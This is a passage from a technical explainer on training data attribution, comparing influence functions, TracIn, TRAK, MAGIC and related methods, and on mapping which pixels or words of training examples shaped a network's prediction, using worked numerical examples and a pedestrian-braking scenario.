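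Suppose the braking network's training set contains forty nearly identical frames of one person crossing in front of a green field. A search by resemblance would retrieve these frames. Removing any one of them would hardly change the man's score, because the network would learn the same thing from the other thirty-nine. The most influential image could be the only frame that shows a person half outside the picture, and removing it might lower the score to 0.85. A ProtoPNet might display a patch showing a pair of legs from another scenario. If the developer deleted the frame containing that patch and retrained the network, a similar patch from a neighbouring frame would probably replace it.

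In real networks, too, the training images closest to a test image can differ from those that most influenced the prediction. Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. For each test image they listed the nearest training images by distance and the most influential ones, and the two lists shared only about 1% of their images. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, studied a network that distinguishes dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. A developer repairing the training data therefore can't rely on images just because they look relevant.

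### Estimating the effect of removing one example

Koh and Liang adapted the *influence function*, which statisticians developed in the 1970s for much smaller models. They calculate how the model would change if an example counted very slightly more or less in training, instead of removing the example.

Let *z* now stand for one training example, image and label together, and let *R*(*θ*) be the average loss over all *N* examples. Training with a little extra weight *ε* on *z* gives the parameters

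$$\hat{\theta}_\varepsilon = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \big[R(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z, \theta)\big]$$

At a minimum all slopes are zero, so the new parameters satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat{\theta}_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat{\theta}_\varepsilon) = 0$$

The parameters have moved only a small distance *Δ* from the original ones, *θ̂*, where the slopes of *R* were zero. Their slopes have therefore changed by about *HΔ*. The *Hessian* *H* is a table of curvatures, which gives the rate at which each slope of *R* changes as each parameter changes. Dropping terms that contain both *ε* and *Δ* leaves

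$$H\Delta + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat{\theta}) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta \approx -\varepsilon\, H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z, \hat{\theta})$$

The gradient gives the direction in which the example moves the parameters, and the inverse Hessian adjusts for the effect on the other examples. The parameters hardly move in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving that way would quickly raise the loss on other examples. The same gradient moves them much further in flat directions.

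The last step converts the change in parameters into a change in the loss on the image in question, *z*<sub>test</sub>, by multiplying it by that image's own gradient. Removing *z* means setting *ε* to −1/*N*, which gives

$$\ell_{\text{without } z} - \ell \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \hat{\theta})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat{\theta})$$

If the result is positive, the loss would rise without *z*, so *z* supported the label of *z*<sub>test</sub>, while a negative result means *z* worked against that label.

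For a network with 10 million parameters, the Hessian has 10<sup>14</sup> entries and would fill 400 TB at four bytes each. Koh and Liang never compute the full matrix. Software can multiply the Hessian by any list of numbers in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and repeating this many times gives an approximation of *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*ℓ*(*z*<sub>test</sub>). This approximation is computed once per test image and used for the whole training set, but the software still needs the gradient of every training example. As *Concept-TRAK* (2025) points out, it must compute those gradients again for each new test image, since storing them at full length would take 4 TB for 100,000 examples.

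The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of a neural network. The loss may curve downwards in some directions and be so flat in others that the estimate becomes very large. Koh and Liang therefore use *damping*, which adds a constant *λ* to the curvature in every direction, replacing *H* with *H* + *λI*. With *λ* = 0.01, the estimated movement shrinks by a factor of 11 in a direction of curvature 0.001 but barely changes in a direction of curvature 10. As a result, damping can change the order of the list as well as the scores. Barshan and colleagues used 0.1 for one network and 0.001 for another model, so anyone reproducing a list needs to know the value.

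### A line through three points

In a model with a single parameter, anyone can check the estimate by hand. Let the prediction be *wx*, and fit *w* by least squares to the examples (1, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 4). The best value is

$$w = \frac{1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 4}{1^2 + 1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{10}{6} = \frac{5}{3}$$

so the prediction at *x* = 2 is 3.33. Without (2, 4), the best *w* is 1 and the prediction is 2.00. Removing the example lowers the prediction by 1.33.

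The influence function here uses half the squared error as the loss. The gradient of the loss on (2, 4) is (3.33 − 4) × 2 = −1.33, and the Hessian is the average of *x*<sup>2</sup>, which is 2. Removing the example should change *w* by ⅓ × (−1.33) / 2 = −0.22 and the prediction at *x* = 2 by −0.44, which is only a third of the true drop.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss with (2, 4) still in the training set. This example contributes 4 of the 6 units in the sum of squares, a share that statisticians call its *leverage*. Without it, the other two hold *w* in place much less firmly. For least squares, dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage gives the exact answer:

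$$\frac{0.44}{1 - \tfrac{4}{6}} = 1.33$$

Each copy of (1, 1) has a leverage of only ⅙, and the estimate is much better. The estimated rise from removing one copy is 0.22, and the true rise is 0.27.

In a training set of 100,000 frames, most examples have low leverage. The exceptions are examples that show something no other example does, such as the only frame with a wheelchair user. A developer has good reason to ask what the network would do without such a frame, but the influence function could badly underestimate the effect of removing it.

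Copies cause a different problem. Removing both copies of (1, 1) raises the prediction by 0.67, more than twice the effect of removing one. The difference could be much larger with forty near-identical video frames, because removing one frame has almost no effect, while removing the whole scene may have a large one. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, consider this a reason not to define influence by removal. A developer could instead treat each scene as one example, but adding up the influence scores of its frames would give only a rough estimate. In the least-squares example, the estimates for the two copies add up to 0.44, compared with the actual change of 0.67.

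### Dividing up the score

*Representer points* avoid the inverse Hessian by explaining only the last layer. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed the method. Let *h<sub>i</sub>* be the embedding of training example *i*, the list of numbers that enters the last layer, and let *f* be the pedestrian score before the network converts it into a probability. Then

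$$f(x_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, h_i^{\top} h_{\text{test}}, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda N}\,\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_i}$$

Here *λ* is the strength of the penalty on large weights in the last layer, not the damping constant. Setting the gradient of the penalised loss to zero makes the last layer's weights a sum over the training embeddings, which gives the formula.

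Each training example's share is its resemblance to the new image multiplied by a coefficient, which is the example's label minus the network's output for it. If the network gives one pedestrian frame a probability of 0.70 and another 0.99, and both resemble the new image equally, the first counts thirty times as much. Frames without a pedestrian have negative coefficients.

The shares add up to the score only if training used the penalty and brought the last layer to a point where all slopes are zero. Pruthi and colleagues had to train the last layer further to reach such a point. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that the method is numerically more stable than influence functions but ignores how examples shaped the earlier layers. If the network learned to respond to shadows in an early layer, representer points can't show which frames caused this. However,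 they need little storage. For 100,000 images, software stores the same 0.2 GB of embeddings and one coefficient per image and class.

### Following the loss during training

Pruthi and colleagues divide up the training run instead. Their method, *TracIn*, records how much the loss on the test image falls at every step that uses a given training example. The three points show how it works. Start at *w* = 0, take one gradient step per example with a step size of 0.1, and follow the loss on (2, 4):

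| Step | *w* after the step | Loss on (2, 4) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 8.00 | |
| First (1, 1) | 0.100 | 7.22 | 0.78 |
| Second (1, 1) | 0.190 | 6.55 | 0.67 |
| (2, 4) | 0.914 | 2.36 | 4.19 |

The three reductions add up to 5.64, the total drop in the loss. Integrated gradients have the same property for pixels, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes TracIn as the integrated gradients of training examples. Mukund Sundararajan co-developed both methods.

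A TracIn score doesn't estimate how much the loss would change if the example were absent. Without the first (1, 1), this short run ends with a loss of 2.60, which is 0.24 higher rather than 0.78 higher, because the later steps compensate for most of the difference. Whether an example raises or lowers the loss can also depend on how long training lasts. Once *w* is above 1, each further step on (1, 1) lowers *w* and raises the loss on (2, 4). In the fully fitted model, removing a copy of (1, 1) would lower that loss.

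Real training runs process examples in batches and save the parameters only now and then. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use a few of these saved copies, called *checkpoints*:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) \approx \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta_t)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_t)$$

The sum includes every checkpoint *t*, and *η<sub>t</sub>* is the step size at that checkpoint. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on the training example also lowers it on the test image.

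The choice of checkpoints affects which examples are found. When Pruthi and colleagues searched for wrong labels in CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint returned more images of deer and frogs, and a later one returned more trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. Checkpoints from the very end of training carry little information, since the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. The original definition assumes that each training step uses a single example and a very simple optimiser, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic.

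TracIn needs a gradient for each training example at each checkpoint. Storing these gradients for a model with 10 million parameters and 100,000 training images takes 4 TB per checkpoint, so engineers usually restrict TracIn to the last layer or compress the gradients.

The simplest version uses only the final parameters and ignores the step size. Because a training example with a very large gradient then scores highly for almost any test image, some engineers divide by the lengths of both gradients. The result is the *gradient cosine similarity*:

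$$\cos(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\nabla \ell(z)^{\top}\, \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert \nabla \ell(z) \rVert\, \lVert \nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}}) \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two examples' gradients ranges from −1 to 1 and requires computing one gradient per training example. A score of 1 means that both examples would move the parameters in the same direction. A training example can score 1 even if its gradient was too small to have a noticeable effect, so the cosine measures resemblance more than influence.

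### Training many networks, or imitating it

*Datamodels* take the opposite approach and retrain on a huge scale. The developer draws thousands of random subsets of the training data, trains a network on each, and records the score that each network gives to the image in question. She then fits a linear formula that predicts the score from the list of examples in the subset:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big(\beta^{\top} \mathbf{1}_{S_j} - f_j\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

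Here **1**<sub>*S<sub>j</sub>*</sub> is a list with a 1 for every example in subset *S<sub>j</sub>* and a 0 for every other example, and *f<sub>j</sub>* is the score after training on that subset. The coefficient *β<sub>i</sub>* is the attribution of example *i*, and the penalty sets the coefficients of unimportant examples to zero. *Datamodels* (2022) reports that such formulas predict the average output of networks trained on new subsets almost perfectly.

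The coefficients apply to subsets of the size used for the fit. Without the penalty, fitting the formula to all pairs from the three points gives coefficients of 1, 1 and 2.6 for the prediction at *x* = 2. They reproduce the result for every pair exactly, but for the full set they give 4.6, whereas the true prediction is 3.33.

According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a good fit may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. At three minutes each, 100,000 runs would keep one processor busy for about seven months. A carmaker's production network takes far longer to train, so the total time would increase in proportion.

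*TRAK* replaces most of that retraining with a calculation. It consists of five steps:

1. Treat the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. Each example's gradient then plays the role of its input features.
2. Multiply every gradient by the same random table of numbers to shorten it, for example from 10 million numbers to 4,000. This roughly preserves the products between gradients.
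3. Apply the formula for removing an example from a simple classifier (logistic regression) to the shortened gradients.
4. Repeat with several networks trained on random subsets, and average.
5. Set small scores to zero and shrink the rest.

For one network, the third step gives

$$\tau_i = \phi_{\text{test}}^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

where *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the shortened gradient of the output for example *i*, *Φ* is the table of all of them, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The inverse in the middle does the work of the inverse Hessian.

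The original formula for logistic regression also divides by one minus a leverage term, the correction that turned 0.44 into 1.33 above. Park and colleagues leave it out because it had little effect on their estimates. A small effect is plausible for ordinary examples in a large training set, but a manufacturer interested in rare examples should include the correction.

If each training example's gradient is shortened to 4,000 numbers, the gradients for 100,000 examples take up 1.6 GB per network, and software can reuse them for every new image. Park and colleagues used a handful of trained networks and report results comparable to those of datamodels with less than a hundredth of the computation.

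### Differentiating through the training run

Since 2025 researchers have been able to compute the influence of an example without approximating the Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give every training example a weight *a<sub>i</sub>*, normally 1, where 0 means that the example is absent. A training run is a very long calculation that starts with these weights and ends with a network. Software can therefore work backwards through its steps, just as a backward pass goes through the layers of a network:

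$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_{t+1}}{\partial a_i}$$

*L* is the loss on the test image at the end of training, and *T* is the number of steps. The second factor is the change that example *i* made to the parameters at step *t*. The first is the effect of that change on the final loss, including how later steps reinforced or undid it. TracIn instead uses the loss at step *t*. In the short run above, MAGIC estimates that the final loss would rise by 0.23 without the first (1, 1), which is close to the true 0.24.

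Working backwards through training requires the parameters at every step, and storing them for a run of 30,000 steps with 10 million parameters would take 1.2 TB. An algorithm called REPLAY keeps only a few of these intermediate models. *GUILD* (2026) describes how it recovers the others by starting from the most recent saved model and repeating the training steps in between. The number of models in memory grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, *T*, reaching about 15 for 30,000 steps. In practice, one attribution takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

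Ilyas and Engstrom call the result the exact influence function, but only the derivative is exact. For the fully fitted line, it again gives a drop of 0.44, but the true drop is 1.33. The prediction is most accurate when the developer removes a small random part of a large training set. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining when 1% of the data was removed, and they became less accurate as more was removed.

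The method also requires the manufacturer to be able to repeat the training run exactly, with the same starting parameters, example order and random numbers. Small changes in the weights must have smooth effects, and many standard training procedures have to be modified to meet this condition. Long runs can also fail numerically. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models in *MathaMAGICal*, the running gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps this compounds to a factor of more than 10<sup>50</sup>, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient produced finite scores, but they barely predicted the results of retraining. Scores computed over windows of 100 steps worked well, but they cover only what the network learned during those steps.

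Each test image needs its own pass through the training run, so explaining 500 outputs takes 500 passes. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by processing weighted mixtures of test images and reconstructing the individual scores, but this is considerably less accurate. With 50 passes for 500 CIFAR-10 images, the better of the paper's two methods for this purpose reached a correlation of 0.34 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.91 for all 500 passes.

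The methods also differ in which network they describe. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, stress that training twice on the same data can give two different networks, because the starting parameters and the order of examples are random. MAGIC describes one particular run, while datamodels and TRAK average over several. A crash investigator needs an explanation of the particular network that was in the car, while the average is what a developer needs when deciding which scenes to record for the next version. The difference is large for single examples. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the two rankings of the same training examples had a correlation of at most 0.09.

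The table compares the methods for a single output. "Once" marks work that software can reuse for later outputs.

| Method | What the score measures | Main computation | What the manufacturer must store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | How alike the network represents two images | One forward pass per training image, once | One embedding per image |
| ProtoPNet | How well a stored patch matches the input | One forward pass, after training a special network | The prototypes |
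| Influence function | Estimated effect of removal near the final parameters | Repeated Hessian products, and one gradient per training example | Final parameters and training data |
| Representer points | Share of the last layer's score | Further training of the last layer, once | One embedding per image and one coefficient per class |
| TracIn | Fall in the loss at the steps that used the example | One gradient per training example and checkpoint | Checkpoints and training data |
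| Gradient cosine | Agreement between two gradients | One gradient per training example | Final parameters and training data |
| Datamodels | Coefficient in a formula fitted to retrained networks | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs, once | The score from every run and the list of its examples |
| TRAK | Estimated effect of removal, averaged over networks | A handful of training runs and one gradient per example for each, once | Shortened gradients for every network |
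| MAGIC | First-order effect of an example's weight in one run | Three to five times the cost of training | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly |

### Supporting and opposing examples

Pruthi and colleagues call examples with positive scores *proponents* and those with negative scores *opponents*, while Koh and Liang use the terms *helpful* and *harmful*. These last two terms are easy to misread because an example that is harmful for one image may be essential for others. For instance, the frame of an upright cylinder that counts against a pedestrian might prevent the car from braking for bollards.

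Opposing examples can explain errors. Koh and Liang trained a simple linear model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They deliberately removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving four, three of whom had returned. The model then misjudged many children. For one misjudged child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The three who had returned opposed the correct answer, and the fourth supported it. The model's coefficients didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child.

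Whether a training example counts as supporting or opposing a prediction depends on the label the software uses to compute the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the label that the model predicted, so a supporting example is one that made the model more confident in its output, whether or not that output was correct. If a network misses a pedestrian, the images of empty roads that trained it to predict no pedestrian are supporting examples when the label is the network's own output, but opposing examples when it is the correct label. An investigator who doesn't know which label the software used could blame the wrong training examples. Software packages also differ in whether a positive score means that the example helped, because Koh and Liang's formula and the one in *RelatIF* have opposite signs.

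### Why odd examples top the list

Lists of influential examples often begin with images that have little to do with the input. Many of these images are wrongly labelled, ambiguous or unusual. They rank high because an example's gradient is large when the network fits it badly. In logistic regression, the gradient is proportional to one minus the probability the model assigns to the example's label. An example with a probability of 0.02 therefore has a gradient 49 times as large as a similar one with 0.98, and it affects the output for many inputs.

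Developers can use influence scores to find wrong labels. Koh and Liang, like Pruthi and colleagues, compute each training example's influence on its own loss and inspect the highest scores first. Influence scores are less helpful to someone who wants to understand one output, because the same examples can recur for many different inputs. Barshan and colleagues listed the five most influential training examples for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The lists contained only 4,869 different examples, and the network gave their labels an average probability of 0.51.

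*Relative influence* corrects for this by dividing the influence of an example by how far it would move the parameters overall:

$$\frac{\nabla \ell(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)}{\lVert H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z) \rVert}$$

Suppose a network has two parameters and the gradient of the test image is (1, 0). A badly fitted frame with *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*ℓ* = (3, 4) has an influence of 3, and an ordinary frame with (0.9, 0.1) has an influence of 0.9. Dividing each influence by the length of its vector, 5 and 0.91, gives relative influences of 0.6 and 0.99, so the ordinary frame ranks first. Barshan and colleagues propose a second version that divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself, which limits the change in the model's outputs instead of its parameters.

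With either version, the lists for the same 10,000 images contained about 26,400 different examples, and their average probability was above 0.9. The difference is clear in a network that guesses a surname's language. For "Vasyukov", which it correctly classified as Russian, the ordinary list contained Russian names that the network mistook for Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai". The relative list contained "Gasyukov", "Tzarakov" and other names ending in "kov".

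The relative list is more convincing, but it isn't a better estimate of the effect of removing an example. In a test on handwritten digits, removing the top example from the ordinary list and retraining changed the loss on the test image slightly more than removing the top example from the relative list. The ordinary list is also a better starting point for a developer looking for faulty labels, because relative influence ranks many mislabeled examples lower. Barshan and colleagues expect end users to find the relative list more intuitive, but they did not test this with users.

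## Showing which part of a training example mattered

A list of influential training images doesn't show an engineer which parts of them mattered. Training feature attribution addresses this by drawing a saliency map over the training image. A map of the new input can't always show what mattered, because it can only highlight what the input contains. Suppose a network has learned to recognise sheep by a red square that appears in every training image of a sheep. It may then classify a sheep without the square as a cow, and a map of that image can't highlight the missing square.

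### From an influence score to a map

The number that a feature attribution method explains doesn't have to be the network's output. In training feature attribution it is the score *S* that a training data attribution method gives to one training example for one test image. The simplest map consists of the slopes of this score with respect to the pixels of the training image:

$$M = \nabla_{x_{\text{train}}}\, S(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}})$$

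The software ranks the training images by *S* and picks a few from the top or bottom of the list. For each one, it then holds the parameters and the test image fixed and computes how much *S* would change if each pixel of the training image changed slightly. Since *S* usually contains gradients, the software has to differentiate a gradient, which takes more time and memory than computing an ordinary saliency map.

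Koh and Liang already computed such slopes in 2017, but used them to alter training images so that the network would make mistakes. Bacha and George turned the slopes into a display for image networks. Their score is the gradient cosine similarity, and they smooth the map with SmoothGrad, using about 50 noisy copies of the training image. They also tried influence functions, which often retrieved outliers. With very heavy damping, relative influence ranks training images in the same order as the gradient cosine.

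The gradient cosine measures resemblance more than influence, so the map shows which pixels affect how similarly the two images would change the network's parameters. It doesn't show how the output would change if a developer erased those pixels and retrained the network.

The same training image can produce different maps for different test images. Bacha and George used a training photograph of a person with a dog. The map highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. However, the two test images had different labels, and Grad-CAM can produce separate maps for "person" and "dog" from a single photograph. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the map depends on anything in the test image beyond its label.

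### One feature of one example

The correct training feature attribution is easy to calculate for a small linear model. Bacha and George use ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty *λ* on large weights. The rule to learn is *y* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>. All training examples but one have *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so they contain no information about the weight of *x*<sub>2</sub>. The remaining example is (0, *c*) with label *c*, and the test input is (0, *t*).

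The prediction splits exactly into one share for each feature *k* of each training example *i*:

$$f(x_*) = \sum_i \sum_k y_i\, x_{ik}\, (A x_*)_k, \qquad A = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

Here *X* is the table of training inputs and *x*<sub>*</sub> is the test input. Let *c* = 2, *λ* = 1 and *t* = 3. Then *Ax*<sub>*</sub> is (0, 0.6), so every example whose second feature is 0 gets nothing. The second feature of the remaining example gets 2 × 2 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is the whole prediction. (The correct answer is 3, and the penalty causes the shortfall.)

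The result is this clear only because the informative example contains a single feature. Suppose the training data are (1, 0) with label 1 and (1, 1) with label 2, there is no penalty, and the test input is (0, 1). The model correctly predicts 1. The second feature of the second example gets +4, but the first feature gets −2 in that example and −1 in the other, even though the test input doesn't contain it. These shares are correct, because the second feature's weight can only be determined by comparing the two examples, but a heatmap of them would be much harder to interpret.

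Bacha and George also use a different calculation for deep networks, which would produce a blank map in their own ridge example. The gradients of the informative example and the test input already point in the same direction, so their cosine is 1. This is the highest possible value, so its slope with respect to every training feature is 0. The ridge example illustrates what the method is meant to find, but it isn't evidence that the slopes of the cosine will find it.

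### The sheep without a red square

Bacha and George tested their method on a shortcut they had planted. They took a network already trained on a large set of photographs and trained it further to distinguish sheep from cows. They put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep and left the validation and test images unchanged. The network quickly learned to rely on the square and often misclassified sheep in the test images as cows.

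For one of these errors, the gradient cosine retrieved training images of sheep with the square, and the map over the most influential image highlighted the square instead of the animal. Grad-CAM, run on the test image, mainly highlighted the sheep. A developer who saw only the Grad-CAM map might conclude that the network had used the right part of the image but failed to recognise the animal.

This is the clearest demonstration of what the joint display can add, but the comparison favours it. Every sheep in the training images came with a square, so a developer would probably have noticed the squares in the retrieved images without a map. Grad-CAM might also have highlighted the square if Bacha and George had run it on a training image. The map would be more useful for a shortcut that looks natural, such as the shadow at a pedestrian's feet, because a developer could look at dozens of retrieved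 frames without suspecting the shadow.

The method can also help explain errors that nobody planted. In another of Bacha and George's examples, a network classified a sheep as a dog. Two training images most opposed the correct answer. One showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other contained both a dog and a sheep, and the map highlighted the dog.

A second experiment with a planted shortcut tested whether the map responds to how much the network relies on the shortcut. Bacha and George trained small networks to distinguish dogs, ships and cars, and added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs. They put the same patch on test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the networks classified more of these ships as dogs, and a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels in the harmful training images fell inside the patch.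 This trend is better evidence than a single picture, although they used only five test ships at each of the 17 settings.

### One further training step

Most training images have no planted square, so Bacha and George also tested whether training on the highlighted pixels affects the test image's loss. They trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and set the other 10% aside. For each of 50 test images, they selected the 20 set-aside images with the highest gradient cosine, which gave 1,000 pairs. In each selected image, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels and replaced the rest with the dataset average. They then trained the network for one step on the altered image and measured the change in the test image's loss. For comparison, they repeated this with randomly chosen pixels.

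| Pixels kept | Change in loss, random pixels | Change in loss, highest-scoring pixels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 (−0.116 to −0.030) |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 (−0.215 to −0.108) |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 (−0.164 to −0.068) |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 (−0.100 to −0.015) |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 (−0.057 to +0.016) |
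| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

Keeping the highest-scoring pixels lowered the loss more than keeping random ones, most clearly when 20% were kept. At 70% there was no clear difference, as expected, because the two selections then overlap heavily. The intervals are probably too narrow because they assume the 1,000 pairs are independent, but each test image appears in 20 of them. Oddly, keeping the top 30% of pixels helped less than keeping the top 10%, perhaps because partly blanked images look unlike the network's training images.

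Bacha and George describe this test as retraining, but the network takes only one more training step, on an image it had never used in training. The result shows that the map can find pixels that would help the network if it trained on the image next. An investigator wants to know which pixels the network did learn from. Finding out would require erasing the highlighted regions from the training images, retraining the network from the start and checking whether the output changes.

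### Earlier work on text

Researchers applied this idea to text before images. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, give the example of a network that detects toxic tweets. For the harmless tweet "yo! that's sick", retrieval might find the training example "shut up!", and a reader would naturally assume that the words mattered. If the display highlights the exclamation mark, the reader can see that the network may have learned to treat punctuation as a sign of toxicity.

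They propose a procedure for finding such shortcuts:

1. Assemble a validation set, if possible from difficult cases.
2. For each case, retrieve the most and least influential training texts and score the words in them.
3. Count which words keep recurring among the top scores, or look through the heatmaps for patterns that no single word reveals.
4. Change the suspected feature in the validation texts and check whether the outputs change.

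Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the first step is the hardest. In the braking example, the developer would need images of people without shadows or shadows without people. If every validation image looks like the training images, the network makes few errors that could reveal the shortcut.

The main test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues used film reviews that contained a numerical rating such as "8/10", which a network can read instead of judging the text. Replacing each rating with its opposite changed the network's output for 34 of the 100 test reviews, so the network used the ratings, though not for every review. The researchers then checked how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring words. Integrated gradients on the test review found one in 78% of cases, and the best joint method found one in 99%. The joint method selected training reviews by their similarity to the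 test review and fitted a simple classifier to find the words that separated the most similar reviews from the least similar ones.

The other five joint methods scored between 48% and 98%, and two of them did worse than integrated gradients alone. A developer who doesn't yet know the shortcut can't tell which combination will find it. The test was also favourable because every test review contained a rating.

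Joint methods have a clearer advantage when the shortcut is a pattern instead of a single word. Some networks predict that one sentence follows from another whenever the two use the same words. For example, they would predict that "the banker is tall" follows from "the banker is in a tall building". In the test set for this shortcut, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so highlighting words in the test input doesn't reveal the shortcut. The training sentences also contain words that don't overlap, and with the best joint method, the top-scoring training word appeared in both sentences in 80.9% of cases, compared with 16.7% for random words.

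Nine graduate students also tried to find planted shortcuts, such as particular first names that appeared only in positive reviews. Each student looked at ten misclassified reviews per task and could test ideas by typing new text into the network. Their accuracy in identifying the planted words was 3.7% with influential training reviews alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with a joint method. Most of those who saw only the training reviews gave up early. Students using the joint method also ran the network more often (28.6 times on average, compared with 22.1 for integrated gradients) and spent about two minutes longer, so part of the improvement may come from the extra testing. Nine people are too few to establish how large the benefit is.

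### DENSO's shared features

An explanation can also connect an output to the training data without identifying any particular training example. In *Network Analysis for Explanation*, Kuwajima and Tanaka (2017) built such a system, intended for automated driving and other safety-critical uses. Kuwajima worked for DENSO, a Japanese car-parts supplier. They tested it on a public network for everyday photographs, not one from a car.

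The system works with the 256 feature maps in the network's last convolutional layer. It marks a feature as active if its highest value in the new image is large compared with its average on training images. It then looks up which features were most often active in training images of the predicted class. The explanation consists of the features that are both active in the new image and on that list. A person has already looked at images that activate each feature and labeled it in words, so the system can print up to three reasons.

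The network classified a photograph of a bird on a tiled roof as a snake. The explanation was "squiggle", and the edges of the tiles did form wavy lines. A developer could learn from this label, but many others were less helpful. One reason given for recognising an ambulance was "rubber tires or heads of birds", because the same feature responded to both.

The overlap also leaves out how the later layers use each feature. A feature can be active in the new image and common in training images of ambulances without raising the ambulance score. A feature that responds to roads, for instance, may be equally common in images of every other kind of vehicle.

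In 2017 Kuwajima and Tanaka presented six sample explanations and judged them only by inspection. Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi added two tests in *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process* (2019). In the first, accuracy for a sample class fell faster when they removed the features common in that class from the network than when they removed random ones. This is evidence that those features matter for the class, but not that they determined any particular output.

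For the second test, crowd workers completed 12,800 rating tasks. On average, 75% of them agreed that the listed features matched the image, and 70% agreed that an object with those features would belong to the predicted class. These figures measure plausibility. The network recognised one barber chair with high confidence, although the explanation mentioned sharp roofs or caps and workers saw no connection. Either the network used something people wouldn't, or the labels were wrong, and the ratings can't show which.

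### Rebuilding a patient from other patients

*SimplEx* explains an input as a mixture of known examples and then scores the features of each one. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, developed it with medicine as the main application. The user chooses a set of examples, called the corpus, and the software looks for the mixture of their embeddings that comes closest to the embedding *h* of the new input:

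$$\min_w \ \Big\lVert h - \sum_c w_c h_c \Big\rVert, \qquad w_c \ge 0, \quad \sum_c w_c = 1$$

In one example, a network predicted that a patient named Joe would die of prostate cancer. The mixture representing him was 66% Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34% Max, who had survived. Because the network's last layer is linear, combining Bill's and Max's scores with the same weights also approximately reproduces Joe's scores, which the network then converts into probabilities.

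SimplEx scores the features by extending integrated gradients from the output to the embedding. It moves from a baseline, such as an average patient, to Bill, and records how far each of Bill's features shifts the embedding in Joe's direction. Once each corpus patient's scores are multiplied by that patient's weight, all the scores add up to 1 if the mixture matches Joe's embedding exactly. Crabbé and colleagues tested the scores on handwritten digits by blacking out the highest-scoring pixels in the corpus images. Removing only a few pixels worsened the mixture more than removing pixels chosen with ordinary integrated gradients. The two methods performed equally well when more pixels were removed.

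The distance that remains after the best mixture is also useful, because it is large when the corpus contains nothing like the new input. Crabbé and colleagues trained a network on American prostate cancer patients and sorted 100 American and 100 British patients by this distance. This separated out the British patients more reliably than sorting by distances based on nearest neighbours. In one case they selected, the choice of corpus changed the conclusion. The network misclassified a British patient, but the mixture from the American corpus showed no sign of a problem, because it contained similar patients whom the network had classified correctly. In the British corpus, the most relevant patient was one the network had also misclassified.

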